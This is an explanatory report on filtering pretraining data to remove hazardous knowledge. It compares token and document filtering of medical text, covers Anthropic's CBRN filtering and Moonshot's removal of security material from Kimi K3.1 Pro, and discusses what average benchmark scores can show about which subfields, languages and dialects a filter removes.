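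Few datasets label individual tokens, so Rathi and Radford created the labels automatically. They used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, and picked out 600 that respond to medical text. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, because running the tool over a whole dataset would take too much compute.

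The classifier's F1 score was 0.894. If it wrongly flags as many tokens as it misses, about 11% of the tokens it deletes are harmless. Token filtering therefore reduces the deletion of harmless text but doesn't eliminate it.

### How much better token filtering was

In one experiment, Rathi and Radford varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with the token filter had a lower loss on biology papers than models trained with the document filter.

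The two methods differed much more in how thoroughly they removed medical knowledge. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

The 7,000 figure probably overstates the benefit of token filtering, because Rathi and Radford used the same labelling method to choose which tokens to test. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so they did lose knowledge. Exam questions give less clear evidence of a benefit for biology. Biology scores were slightly lower with token filtering than with no filter, and about the same as with document filtering.

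Token removal also made the knowledge harder to restore. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data as a model treated with RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. With document filtering, the model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

### What happens to questions in the deleted subject

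People will still ask a filtered model about the subject removed from its training data. When Rathi and Radford gave their models common health questions, the token-filtered models were at least ten times less likely than the unfiltered one to answer correctly, and their answers seldom indicated a lack of knowledge. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips.

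A developer can train the model to refuse such questions instead, and the choice of filter affects how well this works. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so users who never ask about medicine would also have received worse service.

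Both filters make it harder for a model to draw fine distinctions within the filtered subject. Models trained on filtered data could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learns to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, a developer who deletes all of virology can't expect the model to refuse only the dangerous questions about viruses.

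Rathi and Radford found that a weak classifier can still remove a subject effectively if the developer lowers its threshold and has enough computing power for pretraining. The developer gets the same safety as with a better classifier, but the lower threshold removes more harmless text from neighbouring fields.

### Filtering at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers used a classifier to find harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities.

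The percentage makes the effect look larger than it was in absolute terms. A summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the accuracies as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Results from a model this weak can't show how much knowledge a filter would remove from a stronger one. The tests of useful abilities, which covered MMLU, code and prose, again gave broad averages.

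Other leading developers had disclosed even less by August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and computer security

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied this kind of filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning) and in the tasks for reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

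The table shows how many tasks each model solved on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |

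The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One reason may be that the removal came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Hacking ability may also be harder to remove than facts about viruses, because a model that is good at reading and writing code already has most of the skills that hacking requires.

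Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company also argued that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that get little attention.

These two aims conflict. Checking an old program for flaws takes much the same skill as attacking it, so the drop from 90.5% to 81% may also roughly measure what defenders lost. The measure is only rough because defenders don't always need to write a working attack, and they also have to repair the flaw. AsiaOne, Constantin and Maier mention no separate test of defensive work. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, but that doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro got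 worse at finding or fixing security flaws.

The safety gain is also limited while attackers can download a stronger model. According to Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open model already scored higher on the test than the filtered K3.1 Pro. Defenders can switch to DeepSeek's model too, so the filter hinders them less than it would if K3.1 Pro were the only open model of its kind.

### What average scores can show about coverage

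An unchanged average score is good evidence that a filter has not damaged a model broadly, as the strictest toxicity filter did in Welbl and colleagues' experiment, but it is poor evidence about any one field. If a filter cut accuracy by 20 points in one of MMLU's 57 subjects and the subjects counted equally, the average would fall by only 0.35 points. The test has about 14,000 questions, which gives a model's score a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the loss would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. A model could also get worse at a subfield such as tropical medicine, which has no MMLU subject of its own, without any subject score clearly falling.

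Removal rates would help, but the main results of *Deep Ignorance* give them only by training stage. Rathi and Radford's results don't include rates for subfields, languages or regions either. Maier found no information about K3.1 Pro's training data in Moonshot's announcement.

Filtering medical text could plausibly remove more data from some regions than others, because places with frequent outbreaks produce more writing about disease. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on documents that included a news report on leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sand flies, in wartime Syria. A document filter for medicine would probably delete the whole report, including its account of how the war had disrupted waste collection, whereas a token filter could delete only the description of symptoms.

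A filter that uses a list of English terms would miss most threat-related text in other languages. It would leave ordinary biology text in those languages in the training data, but the model would still learn the dangerous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford tested their classifier's accuracy on FineWeb-Edu, and that test is unlikely to reveal errors on dialect. About a quarter of the classifier's 128,000 training documents also came from FineWeb-Edu, and the rest were mostly academic papers. By the count in *Data Caricatures*, African American English is so rare in FineWeb-Edu that this quarter would be expected to include at most one document written in it.

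Researchers could investigate some of these gaps without training new models. O'Brien and colleagues published models trained with and without the filter, all on the same number of tokens, so anyone can compare them on questions about virology, food safety or outbreaks, written in standard English or in a dialect. Finding out whose text the filter removed would take more work, because they withheld the deleted documents as a precaution. A researcher would have to run the filter again on the published training data and read a sample of what it flags.
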